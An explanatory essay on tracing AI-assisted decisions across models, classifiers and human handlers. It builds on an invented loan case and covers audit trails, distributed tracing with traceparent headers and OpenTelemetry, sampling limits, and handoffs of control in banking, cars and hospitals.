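# Tracing AI decisions across models, classifiers and human handlers

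## A decision made in steps, and what it means to trace it

Tracing an AI-assisted decision means reconstructing how one case reached its outcome: which data went in, which software versions processed them, what each step passed to the next, and which people acted on the result. This would be fairly easy if a single program made the whole decision, but banks, employers and online platforms usually combine several programs and a few people, and some of the software and people belong to other companies. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on the way English courts review public bodies. It argues for reviewing the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions, because problems often start outside the model, for instance in the purpose people use it for or in a designer's wrong assumption.

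### An invented loan application

The following case and its figures are invented. A person applies to a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros and uploads a payslip. A language model, which the bank rents from an outside provider, extracts the figures but returns a monthly income of 1,300 euros instead of 3,100. A scoring program from a second supplier uses the extracted figures to calculate a default risk of 0.31. With the correct income, it would have calculated 0.08. The bank's own rule approves applications that score below 0.10 and refers those above 0.25 to a person, with the note "recommend decline". The case waits 19 hours and then moves to the ticketing system of a contractor that reviews applications for the bank. A handler there declines the application 40 seconds after opening it.

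If the model had read the payslip correctly, the bank would have approved the loan without anyone looking at it. All the later software worked as designed on the number it received.

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. A language model takes in text (often images too) and produces text. A *classifier* is a narrower model that gives each case a label or a score, here 0.31. The score has no effect until somebody picks a *threshold*, the value at which the treatment of a case changes. The bank picked 0.10 and 0.25 and could change both without changing the classifier. A *queue* is the line in which cases wait for the next step, and a *handler* is the person who takes a case from the queue and acts on it. A *handoff* is the passing of a case from one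 step to the next, and all the steps together form a *decision chain*.

An *event* is something that happens at one moment in the chain and that a system can record, such as the model returning 1,300, the ticket arriving or the handler pressing "decline". The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on AI logging from the European standards body CEN that went out for comment in May 2026, also counts an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, if the contractor's procedure requires handlers to open the payslip and this handler did not, the omission is an event, and probably the one an investigator would most like to find in the file.

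A *log* is a stored series of event records. An *audit trail* is a log that somebody keeps as evidence, but the term's meaning has shifted. NIST, the US standards institute, used it only for a series of records of computer events in the *Audit Trails* chapter of its computer security handbook. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) want the trail to link those technical records to approvals, waivers and the people who gave them. In the loan case, a log would record that the 0.25 threshold sent the application to a person. An audit trail in the newer sense would also record who chose 0.25, when, and why.

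### What happened, who could have changed it, and who must answer for it

People who contest a decision like this one tend to ask three questions at once: what happened, who could have changed the outcome, and who must answer for it. These questions require different evidence, and a record can settle only what happened.

Even that requires the record to be true and complete, which nobody can establish by reading the record alone. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a procedure that reads only the record returns the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. The paper includes a constructed record that is false but passes all four of the paper's automatic checks. To catch such a record, an investigator needs something outside it, such as the documents it cites or a second record from a party that the decider does not control. For the loan, the investigator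 would need the payslip itself and the contractor's timestamps to compare with the bank's. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi et al., in which some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

Logs are a poor source of evidence about who could have changed the outcome, because that depends on things that did not happen. The score of 0.08 appears in no log because nobody computed it. To get it, somebody has to run the same version of the classifier on the right income. The handler's position is even harder to judge. A record of permissions may show that the handler had the right to approve the loan, but it probably won't show whether the payslip was on the screen or whether the contractor's targets left time for more than 40 seconds. Cobbe and colleagues call this gap "unwitting opacity", which arises when the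 people who run a process do not think to record its organisational side, perhaps because they do not see that it matters.

They also warn that an incomplete record can mislead an investigator about where a decision went wrong. An investigator who has only the contractor's log sees a 40-second review and blames the handler. The classifier's log alone shows a plausible score for a low income, so nothing looks wrong. The error can be seen only by comparing the payslip with the extracted figure.

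Who must answer for the outcome depends on law, contracts and official roles. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Brandes uses this definition, as do Cobbe and colleagues. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Logging events does not create this relationship. If the bank and the contractor had signed a different contract the week before, a different company might have to answer for part of the outcome, even if every event in the loan case had been the same. Theories of responsibility disagree about how to divide blame among many contributors, but applying any of them takes more than a list of events.

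An accurate record also doesn't establish whether the decision was right. Brandes rightly separates the record's accuracy from the decision's correctness, because an accurate record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the mistake.

### Traceability, explainability, transparency and auditability

*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which inputs, versions, settings and people produced an outcome. Writers on AI agree more on the term than on what should be traced. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends it beyond how a system works to how people built it and for what purpose. CEN's draft, in a note on the EU AI Act, ties traceability to how the system functions. The logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. In the loan case, the classifier ran as the version its supplier sold,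 for the purpose the supplier intended, and gave the correct score for an income of 1,300. Logs could satisfy CEN's definition for the classifier without answering the applicant's question, which is about a single case rather than the system.

People often use three other terms in place of traceability. *Explainability* concerns why a model gave a certain output, *transparency* concerns what an organisation discloses, and *auditability* concerns whether an outsider can check the system against a standard. Each of the four can exist without the others, as variants of the loan case show.

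A bank that keeps the payslip, the model version, the figure 1,300, the score, the ticket and the handler's name can trace the refusal from end to end. It has this traceability even if nobody can say why the language model swapped two digits, the applicant is told only "declined", and no outsider may see the files.

As an example of explainability alone, suppose the classifier is a short table that assigns points for income and existing debts. Any employee of the supplier can explain why an income of 1,300 leads to a result of 0.31. But the supplier keeps the table secret and lets nobody test it, and the bank does not record which figures it sent for which applicant.

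A third bank discloses on its website that it uses AI, which data it draws on and what both thresholds are. But it keeps no case files, nobody can explain how its classifier works, and it admits no inspectors. Its disclosures count as transparency, but they would be of little use to an applicant it refused.

Of the four properties, auditability is the hardest to picture without the other three. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders can evaluate a system whether or not it is transparent or explainable. For example, a regulator with the right to feed the classifier 10,000 made-up applications could measure whether equal applicants get equal scores, even if the bank publishes nothing, no one can explain a single score, and no record of any real case survives. This audit would not help the person who wanted 12,000 euros, and Verma and colleagues would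 consider it limited, since they count traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for a good audit.

Real cases mix these properties. In 2019 customers complained that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card credit card, gave women lower credit limits than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. For every person who had complained to the regulator, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income or missed payments. So the regulator could check the decisions and the bank could explain them, but the customers had learned far less. The man whose complaint started the affair said a customer service agent could not explain why his limit differed from his wife's, and federal law required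 the bank to explain only outright refusals.

Sources differ on how transparency, explainability and traceability relate. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how", and a third property, interpretability, answers "why". *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) says that explainability contributes to transparency, and transparency to traceability. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) treats traceability as the minimum to demand when a full explanation is not possible. The loan case supports this last view, because the bank can show that the model swapped the digits without knowing why it did.

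### Who owes the explanation, and who holds the evidence

The refused applicant will turn to the bank, which may not be able to give a proper answer. Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation owes an explanation, but that this organisation frequently lacks the evidence to give one. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt (the instructions sent along with the data), the configuration, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped a given result.

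In the loan example the pieces might lie as follows.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The payslip; the true income of 3,100 euros | The figure 1,300, the score, the note to the handler |
| Bank | The uploaded payslip, the figure 1,300, the score 0.31, its rule and thresholds, the 19-hour wait, the outcome | The exact version of the language model; the inside of the classifier; what the handler saw and did |
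| Language-model provider | The model version and its own standing instructions to the model | What the figure was for and what became of it |
| Scoring supplier | The classifier, its version history and its training data | The payslip, and so any reason to doubt 1,300 |
| Contractor | The arrival of the ticket, the handler's identity, the 40 seconds, the screens the handler opened | How the score came about; the payslip, unless the bank sent it along |

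Only the applicant would spot the wrong income at a glance, and the applicant never sees it. The bank is better placed to find the error than Jankov and Piernot's general description suggests. It has both income figures, one in an uploaded document and the other in a database field, and anyone who compared them would find the error in a minute. But the bank cannot, on its own, say which version of the model made the mistake, confirm that the right income would have led to 0.08, or tell the applicant why a human reviewer agreed with the automated result.

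Asking the suppliers may not close these gaps. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain built on a language model can see only the prompts it added, although the others' prompts also change the output. The rule that turned 0.31 into "recommend decline" could be missing from both logs, because the supplier's ends with the score and the contractor's begins with the note. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes the general problem that when each system logs independently, the information on how their outputs were combined is lost.

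Sometimes the evidence needed to trace a decision was never recorded. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models and agents. It found no default record that fixes the model version, instructions, tools and settings by a fingerprint that is computed from their content and changes whenever the content does. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 kept version numbers by default, but the names that point to those versions can be reassigned to other versions. The survey covers only documentation and default settings, so a bank could still build such a record itself.

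Hiring shows the same split between duty and knowledge. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on AI hiring tools. Employers carry the legal liability but often get only high-level summaries from their vendors, while vendors see little of how their tools perform at a given employer. The paper argues that even with full cooperation, no single party would see enough to audit the integrated system for bias, which can arise from the interaction of parts that each look fine alone and may not show in any one case. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for the loan, since a reviewer with all five rows of the table could find the misread income.

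The Apple Card provides a documented example of the split, though it concerns disputed card transactions and not an AI decision. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), a 2017 agreement made Goldman Sachs responsible for investigating the disputes that customers submitted. Apple designed the "Report an Issue" function through which customers submitted them, so Goldman Sachs depended on Apple's software to learn of a dispute. The CFPB ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty, and Goldman Sachs to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million in redress. It ended the order against Apple in September 2025, after Apple had paid.

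For systems of several AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that passes work from one agent to the next, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. Under this guidance, which is not binding, the bank would be responsible for the loan's audit trail. It would need both suppliers and the contractor to keep their records under one shared identifier for the case and to hand them over when the applicant asks.

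## Linking the machine steps: distributed tracing

*Distributed tracing* already provides a way to keep records of software steps under one shared identifier. It follows a single request through programs running on many machines, and engineers have long used it to find the slow or faulty part of a large website. In the loan case, it could link the payslip extraction, the score, the rule and the queue. But its designers built it for debugging, and several of their choices that suit that purpose make a trace weak evidence about one applicant.

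### Traces and spans

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known early account of distributed tracing. It describes a system that Google had run for over two years. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each with its own team. An engineer who noticed that searches were slow might not know which service was at fault, or even which services had taken part. Every machine kept records, but nothing in them showed which entries belonged to the same search.

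Some earlier systems inferred the connections statistically from the timing of the messages. That method needs no change to the programs, but it is imprecise. Google instead attached an identifier to every record. This is also the right choice for a disputed loan, because the bank has to know for certain which score belonged to which applicant.

A *span* is the record of one step, with a name, a start time, an end time and any attributes programmers add. It has its own identifier and the identifier of its *parent*, the span that caused it. Only the first span, the *root*, has no parent. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier and together form the *trace*. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree of spans, even if the spans come from different machines and arrive out of order.

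The tree depends on *context propagation*, passing the identifiers along with the work. A service that receives a request without them can still record what it does, but it cannot attach the record to the tree. Google built context propagation into the few software libraries that almost all its programs shared, so most programmers never had to think about it. Only 73 of its thousands of applications needed some manual help. This worked because nearly all communication between Google's programs ran through one framework, whereas the four companies that handle the loan probably don't share one.

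### The traceparent header

Companies with different tracing tools need a common format for the identifiers. The usual one is in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It defines a *header*, a short line of metadata that travels with a web request, under the name `traceparent`. When the bank's software asks the language model to read the payslip, it might send this invented value:

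```
00-7c1e09d4b2a84f6395de01c8fa3b7260-3f8b12e09c6d47a5-01
```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e09d4b2a84f6395de01c8fa3b7260` | The whole trace; it stays the same at every step |
| Parent identifier | `3f8b12e09c6d47a5` | The caller's current span; it changes with every call |
| Flags | `01` | Eight yes-or-no settings, of which this version uses one: the caller may have recorded the request |

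The bank's software starts the trace when the applicant presses "submit". It opens one span for the application as a whole and another for each call it makes, and it puts the identifier of the current span into the header. The three calls in the loan case would therefore carry these values:

```
to the extraction model   00-7c1e09d4b2a84f6395de01c8fa3b7260-3f8b12e09c6d47a5-01
to the scoring program    00-7c1e09d4b2a84f6395de01c8fa3b7260-5d20f7a3184ebc69-01
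to the review queue       00-7c1e09d4b2a84f6395de01c8fa3b7260-c94a6b0ed1f27738-01
```

Suppose the scoring supplier runs its program as a web service and takes part in the trace. It opens a span of its own and enters `5d20f7a3184ebc69` as the parent. If it called a further service, it would send that service the same trace identifier with its own span as the new parent. The finished tree looks like this, with start times and durations:

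```
process application             14:02:10.000   3.800 s
├─ extract payslip figures      14:02:10.120   3.360 s
├─ score application            14:02:13.510   0.180 s
│  └─ compute default risk      14:02:13.525   0.150 s   (supplier's span)
├─ apply referral rule          14:02:13.700   0.010 s
└─ send to review queue         14:02:13.720   0.040 s
```

An engineer would see at once that the extraction took 88% of the time, but would miss that it returned the wrong income, because every step finished without an error.

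In practice, traces are "often broken", according to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), because a service along the way loses the identifiers or starts a new trace. Some services start a new trace on purpose, for security. If a company accepts trace headers from any outsider, an attacker can mark every request for recording and overload the service, or reuse identifiers until the monitoring data is worthless. W3C also mentions a privacy risk, which it considers more theoretical than practical, that a service could use the identifier to connect several requests from the same transaction. It therefore permits restarts but asks tool makers to limit them. If the language-model provider restarts the trace, the bank's tree ends at the bank's own record of the call, and the provider files its records under an identifier that the bank doesn't have.

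The standard also forbids personal information in the header, whose only purpose is to correlate records, so the bank should not put the applicant's name or customer number there. Instead, it has to keep its own list of which trace belongs to which loan. If it loses that list, even a complete trace is of little use to the applicant.

### Work that waits, and work done in batches

The tree above ends 3.8 seconds after the applicant pressed "submit". The contractor receives the case 19 hours later through a queue, and the header may be lost on the way. *Trace Context* covers only web requests and leaves other channels to extensions and other organisations. W3C's working group included more of these channels in its 2020 charter but dropped them from the 2025 one. The bank and the contractor would have to make sure their queue and ticketing software copies the header's value across.

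If the value does arrive, the contractor's software could add its spans to the bank's tree. A trace of a few seconds would then last most of a day, and many tools handle such long traces badly. The software could instead start a new trace with a *span link*, a pointer that holds an earlier span's trace and span identifiers. A link records that two pieces of work are related without making one the parent of the other.

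Links also help when one operation serves many requests, a problem Google met early. A span can have only one parent. Suppose the contractor's software fetches 60 waiting cases at once. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that in Dapper only one request in such a batch would appear responsible for the work, so the other 59 traces would not show it. With links, the span for the fetch can point to all 60. Links also work when cases merge, for example when a couple applies jointly and a single scoring step uses both payslips.

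However, a link normally points only backwards. The contractor's span holds the identifier of the bank's span, but the bank's software finished its span the day before, when the contractor's span did not yet exist. Somebody who starts from the application therefore needs access to the contractor's records to search them for a link to the bank's span.

### Why timestamps can give the wrong order

Sorting events from several machines by timestamp can put them in the wrong order, because each machine has its own clock and the clocks can show different times.

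Suppose the applicant uploads a second payslip the next morning. The bank's server stamps the upload 09:30:05, and the contractor's server stamps the refusal 09:30:20. The handler appears to have refused the case 15 seconds after the new payslip arrived. But if the contractor's clock is 30 seconds fast, the handler refused it 15 seconds before the upload.

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without trusting clocks. He defined a relation, "happened before", by three rules:

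- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If A happened before B, and B before C, then A happened before C.

If the rules don't connect two events in either direction, Lamport called them concurrent, which means that their order remains open. The upload and the refusal are concurrent in this sense because no message connects them. Now suppose the bank's server had sent the contractor a notice of the new payslip, and the contractor's software had logged its arrival before the refusal. Then the upload happened before the sending, the sending before the arrival and the arrival before the refusal, whatever the clocks showed. (Whether the handler read the notice is a different matter.)

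Dapper's tools used the second rule to correct timestamps. A server cannot receive a request before the caller sends it, and the caller cannot receive the answer before the server sends it. In the loan trace, the bank sent its scoring request at 14:02:13.510 and received the answer at 14:02:13.690. Suppose the supplier's server recorded its work as running from 14:02:11.540 to 14:02:11.690, so it seems to have finished before the bank sent the request. The work must fit between the bank's two times, so the supplier's clock was between 1.97 and 2.00 seconds slow. The tree above uses the middle of that range.

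The contractor's clock can't be corrected this way, because the queue returns no reply. The message shows only that the contractor received the case after the bank sent it, so the 19-hour figure depends on both companies' clocks. The handler's 40 seconds are more reliable, because the contractor's server timed both the opening and the refusal.

### What a span records about an AI system

A shared identifier connects records but does not determine what they contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats and software for tracing, has drafted standard names for the facts a span should record when a program uses generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and the use of tools, such as a database lookup that a model asks for. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, programs in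 which a model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. Version 1.41 of the conventions added a span for workflows, in which several agents or other AI operations work together, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

| Span | Main attributes | Recorded only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider; model requested; model that answered; response identifier; settings; amount of text in and out; why the output stopped | Instructions, input and output |
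| Agent run | The agent's name, identifier and version; the model; the conversation identifier | Instructions, input and output |
| Workflow run | The workflow's name | Input and output |
| Tool use | The tool's name and type; the identifier of the call | Arguments and result |

Two of these attributes would fill gaps in the bank's file. The bank may request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", and get an answer from a specific version, such as "gpt-4-0613". The conventions have a field for each name, though the second is only recommended. That second field would help narrow down which version misread the payslip, unless the provider has since reassigned the name. The response identifier would help even if the provider had restarted the trace, because the bank could quote it when requesting the provider's records.

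The provider field is less dependable. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the bank's software may name one company as the provider when another company's model handled the request. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests checking the model names and server address.

The conventions list operations such as chat, text generation, document retrieval and tool use, but not a classifier's credit score with a threshold. If an agent had called the scoring program as a tool, the span would show the program's name, and would show the result of 0.31 only if the developer had opted in. In the loan case, the bank's own software called the program, so the bank's programmers would have to define their own attributes for the score and for the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25.

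By default, the trace would not contain the misread income either. OpenTelemetry advises tool makers to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer asks for them. It does so because such content is often large and sensitive, storage costs money, privacy rules may apply, and engineers who are allowed to see performance data may not be allowed to see customers' data. A payslip raises all of these concerns. Dapper's designers had also chosen to record the names of calls but not their contents.

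For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing large or sensitive content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference to it on the span. The bank could then let engineers see the trace but restrict the payslip to staff who handle complaints. The guidance left a common format for these references to future work.

The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change on their own schedule. In August they still had the status "Development", and as of the 21st the new repository had no official release. The names can therefore still change, and some already have. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider, and OpenTelemetry said existing tools should keep using the old names unless a developer switches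 to the new ones.

Tools also depart from the conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compared a range of them in May 2026. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and calls the ranking personal, but the faults it lists are specific. Some tools replace the standard names with their own, one records every number as text, and another attaches tool calls to the parent span rather than giving them their own. When names don't match, a dashboard shows zero and reports no error. This is a nuisance for an engineer, but an auditor who searches for model calls under the standard name and finds none might conclude that no model took part.

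### What changes when a trace has to serve as evidence

Sampling is the most serious obstacle, because most traces of a busy service never reach storage. Recording requests slows the service. On a Google web search cluster, Sigelman and colleagues measured a 16.3% rise in average response time when Dapper recorded every request and 9.4% when it recorded one in two. At one in 16 and below, the effect was within measurement error. Dapper's first production version recorded one request in 1,024, and for busy services the rate was often as low as one in 10,000. Even so, Dapper produced more than a terabyte of traces a day, and a second round of sampling discarded some before storage.

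The engineers argued that a small sample is enough because a notable pattern that appears once in a busy service will appear thousands of times. That reasoning works for finding slow servers, but not for the applicant, whose application passes through the system once. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, the chance that the bank still has the trace is about 0.1%.

Overhead is also a much weaker reason to sample loan applications than web searches. Sigelman and colleagues noted that a service with dozens of requests per second can handle the overhead of tracing them all, and few banks receive loan applications at anything like that rate. The bank could record every one. The danger is that it reuses the tracing set-up from its busy website for loans and never changes the sampling rate.

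Even if the bank records everything, its suppliers may not. The flag in the header is a signal to record the request, but suppliers are free to ignore it, and W3C makes clear that it does not guarantee a record. If the scoring supplier and the contractor each keep one trace in ten and choose independently, only one case in a hundred will be complete.

In 2025, OpenTelemetry described a remedy in which every service uses the trace identifier to decide whether to keep a trace. A draft second version of W3C's format lets a tool mark the last 14 characters of the identifier as random, and services can treat them as a number. A service that keeps one trace in ten keeps those whose number falls in the top tenth of the range. Every service then keeps the same cases, and one case in ten has a complete trace. The loan's identifier ends in `de01c8fa3b7260`, which is about 87% of the way up the range,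 so both companies would discard its trace.

Some tools wait to see how a request turns out before deciding whether to keep its trace. The bank could use this method to try to keep every refusal. But the refusal comes 19 hours after the machine steps end, so the software would have to hold all the traces until then or keep every case that the rule refers to a person. And if the bank kept only refusals, nobody could later compare them with approvals to check whether it treated similar applicants alike.

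Many of the traces that sampling keeps are later deleted. Dapper's users wanted traces to remain available for at least two weeks, which is long enough to investigate a software fault, but an applicant may complain about a decision months later.

A tracing system also has to give way when it interferes with the service it observes. Google ran Dapper's collection program at the lowest priority and could switch tracing off as a safety measure. This makes sense for a search engine, where a full log shouldn't cause searches to fail. For loans, a bank might prefer the opposite rule, that the software cannot close a case until it has saved the record. Applicants would sometimes wait longer, but no decision would go unrecorded because the recording system was down.

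The other large gap is the lack of information about people. A span can identify the program that ran, its version and the model it called, but none of the attributes that OpenTelemetry lists for agent spans identifies a person or an approval. In the loan trace, the span for the referral rule would show that the rule ran for 0.01 seconds. A programmer could add the threshold of 0.25 as an extra attribute, but an employee chose that threshold long before the trace began. Evidence of that choice, and of who had the authority to make it, has to come from other records, as does most evidence of what the handler did.

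Google checks new advertisements against its policies with the help of an automated review system. The team that rebuilt one of the services behind these reviews used Dapper throughout the work. They found needless database queries, caught faults in new releases and estimated that response times had improved by two orders of magnitude. The benefits that Sigelman and colleagues report all concern how the software ran, not whether the system had judged an advertisement correctly, which is what an advertiser would mainly care about.

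To get an audit trail from its tracing, the bank would need a second store with different rules. For each application, it would hold the payslip, the extracted figures, the score, the thresholds in force and the model version, along with the loan's case number and the trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's design allows for this, advising that the code that sends content to outside storage run whether or not the tool samples the trace. But the reference to that content is recorded on the span, so if the tool discards the span, nothing links to the stored payslip. The bank can avoid this problem by also writing the trace identifier into the stored file.

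Such a store raises the same worry that led engineers to leave content out, since the bank would hold thousands of payslips for years. It would have to limit who can open them and delete them when it no longer needs them. The ordinary trace can stay as the engineers designed it, because deleting it after two weeks would no longer delete the applicant's evidence.

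## What passes at a handoff: information, control and responsibility

In the loan trace, the handoff to the contractor appears as "send to review queue", a span of 0.04 seconds. The span shows that a message left the bank, but not whether the payslip went with it, what the handler could do about a wrong figure, or which company would be responsible for the refusal. A handoff can transfer some or all of three things: information about a case, control over what happens to it, and responsibility for the outcome.

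Information, control and responsibility also move differently. A sender who passes on information still has it. Control usually has to leave the sender, because two people who can both close a case may reach opposite decisions. Responsibility can pass to the receiver, stay with the sender or end up with both. For example, the contractor may have to answer to the bank for a careless review while the bank still has to answer to the applicant.

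### Letting go and taking over

Exact definitions for control already exist in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200), a 2024 specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | An authorised person or other outside agent that exercises control | The bank's software, then the handler |
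| Control point | A part of a system's interface where a controller can act on it, such as a switch | The "approve" and "decline" buttons |
| Disengagement of control | A controller releases a set of control points | The bank's software puts the case in the queue |
| Engagement of control | A controller takes over a set of control points | The handler opens the case |
| Transfer of control | The controller changes | The two previous rows together |

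The last column applies the definitions a little loosely, because TS 8200 concerns control over an AI system, while the handler takes over only a case and not the scoring program.

A transfer therefore consists of two acts, releasing control and taking it, which can happen at different times. The bank's software released the loan at 14:02:13.760, and the handler took over 19 hours later. Unless the bank could recall the case, nobody controlled it in between. A handler who opens the case takes control of it, even without acting on it. Confirmation is also optional, since ISO/IEC notes only that an engagement can include it.

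The specification notes that both the system and the person may be uncertain during a transfer, and it calls for designers to reduce that uncertainty. But a transfer can meet its definition even if the new controller knows nothing about the case, and the definition leaves open who is responsible for the result. ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), a draft of standard 24970, repeats these definitions and mentions "decision handoffs" between AI systems as something a log can cover. A developer who followed the definitions alone would log who had control and when, which is useful but omits what information and responsibility passed.

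### Four ways a handoff can fail

Passing on only part of a case is often harmless. A handler who asks a colleague for an opinion passes on information but keeps control and responsibility. It causes problems when somebody receives control without the information needed to use it, or is held responsible for something they could not change. A case can also be left with nobody in charge, because letting go and taking over are separate acts and the first can happen without the second.

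In the loan case, the handler probably received control without information. They could approve or decline the loan, but may have seen only the score and the note "recommend decline". Sending the payslip along does not fully solve this. If it is three clicks away and the contractor expects a decision within a minute, the handler in practice still lacks the information.

A handoff can give the handler responsibility without control. Suppose the refusal letter names the handler as the person who made the decision, but the contractor's software blocks approval of any case that scored above 0.25. The handler is then responsible for a refusal that no handler could have prevented. People often blame the person nearest to the outcome anyway, and a letter like this would make that blame official.

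In another version of the case, the handler finds the payslip blurred and asks the bank for a better copy. The contractor's system shows the ticket as "waiting for bank", but the bank's system still shows the application as "with reviewer" because the question arrived as an email rather than a task. Each company believes the other has the case. Each log accurately records what that company's staff did, but an investigator who reads only one will conclude that the other company is late.

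Finally, the case may reach nobody. The bank's software might send it to the queue of a team that the contractor closed last month. The queue accepts the message and reports success, so the trace contains no error. Unlike in the previous example, nobody at the contractor knows the case exists, so nobody there will ask about it.

Requiring confirmation would remedy both of these last failures. The bank would keep the case on its own list until a named person at the contractor accepted it, and would raise an alarm if nobody did so within, say, a day. The bank could then record a missing acceptance as an event. This would not have helped the applicant in the original case, because a handler accepted the application after 19 hours, before the alarm would have gone off, but knew too little about it.

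### Cars that hand control back

Driving is a harder test of these distinctions, because control changes hands within seconds and regulators have had to decide what the car must record.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without the driver having to watch the road. The driver must take over when the system requests it, and the system has to keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a manoeuvre to bring the car safely to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Under this rule, the system should stay in control until the driver has taken over, so there should be no gap like the one in which nobody held the loan.

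The regulation requires a recorder for these exchanges, separate from the one that stores speed and braking in a crash. It must record:

- when somebody activates the system;
- when the driver deactivates it, and whether by a button, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator;
- when the system asks the driver to take over, and why (a planned event, an unplanned one, a driver who is unavailable or unbuckled, a failure);
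- when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, and when the system begins its manoeuvre to stop;
- detected collisions and severe failures.

Each entry records the date, the time to within one second and the software version. One second is too coarse to show the order of events in a crash, so entries with the same timestamp must also show their order.

An investigator can use these entries to establish who had control and why it changed. The entries contain much less about what the driver knew. The recorder logs that a driver was unavailable, but no entry shows whether a driver who grabs the wheel has understood the traffic yet. The entries also do not determine who is responsible for a crash, which depends on national law.

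Most cars on the road have simpler driver assistance, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The driver remains responsible even though the car does much of the driving. When the system switches off, control returns to the driver, who is supposed to be ready but may not be.

In 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes if the car's automated system had been in use at any time within 30 seconds before impact. In 2022 NHTSA reported on its investigation of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver tried to avoid the collision between two and five seconds before it. If the regulator had counted only crashes with Autopilot on at impact,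 it would probably have missed many of these.

Autopilot may switch off because it has detected a situation it cannot handle, or because the driver brakes, so this finding doesn't show that it switched off to shift the blame. The 30-second window also includes some crashes unrelated to the handoff, such as one where the driver switched the system off 25 seconds earlier and drove normally. Tesla's own safety statistics have used a five-second window, which would also include crashes where the system switched off in the last second. The longer window adds crashes in which the driver had taken over but had not yet gained control of the situation. For a regulator trying to find dangerous handoffs, including those crashes justifies the extra false alarms.

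The bank faces the same choice when it counts refusals. If it goes by who acted last, its statistics will attribute every refusal to people and none to software. An equivalent of the 30-second rule would count every refusal that followed a machine's recommendation to decline, however long the case waited in between.

### A hospital method for handing over cases

Hospitals have studied handoffs for longer, because doctors hand over their patients at every shift change. The best-known trial is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014), which tested a method called I-PASS in nine hospitals that train pediatricians in the US and Canada. The researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the hospitals introduced the method and six months after. Nurses searched the patients' records for possible errors, and physicians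 classified them without knowing which period each case came from.

The name stands for five elements. The hospital column below follows the method, and the loan column is an invented adaptation.

| Element | In the hospital | For the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How far the score lies from the thresholds |
| Patient summary | What has happened so far and what the plan is | The extracted figures beside the payslip |
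| Action list | What the next doctor has to do, and when | "Compare the income with the payslip" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | "If the income is wrong, correct it and run the score again" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor restates the main points and asks questions | The handler types in the income shown on the payslip |

Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which is some evidence that the later patients weren't simply healthier. The spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

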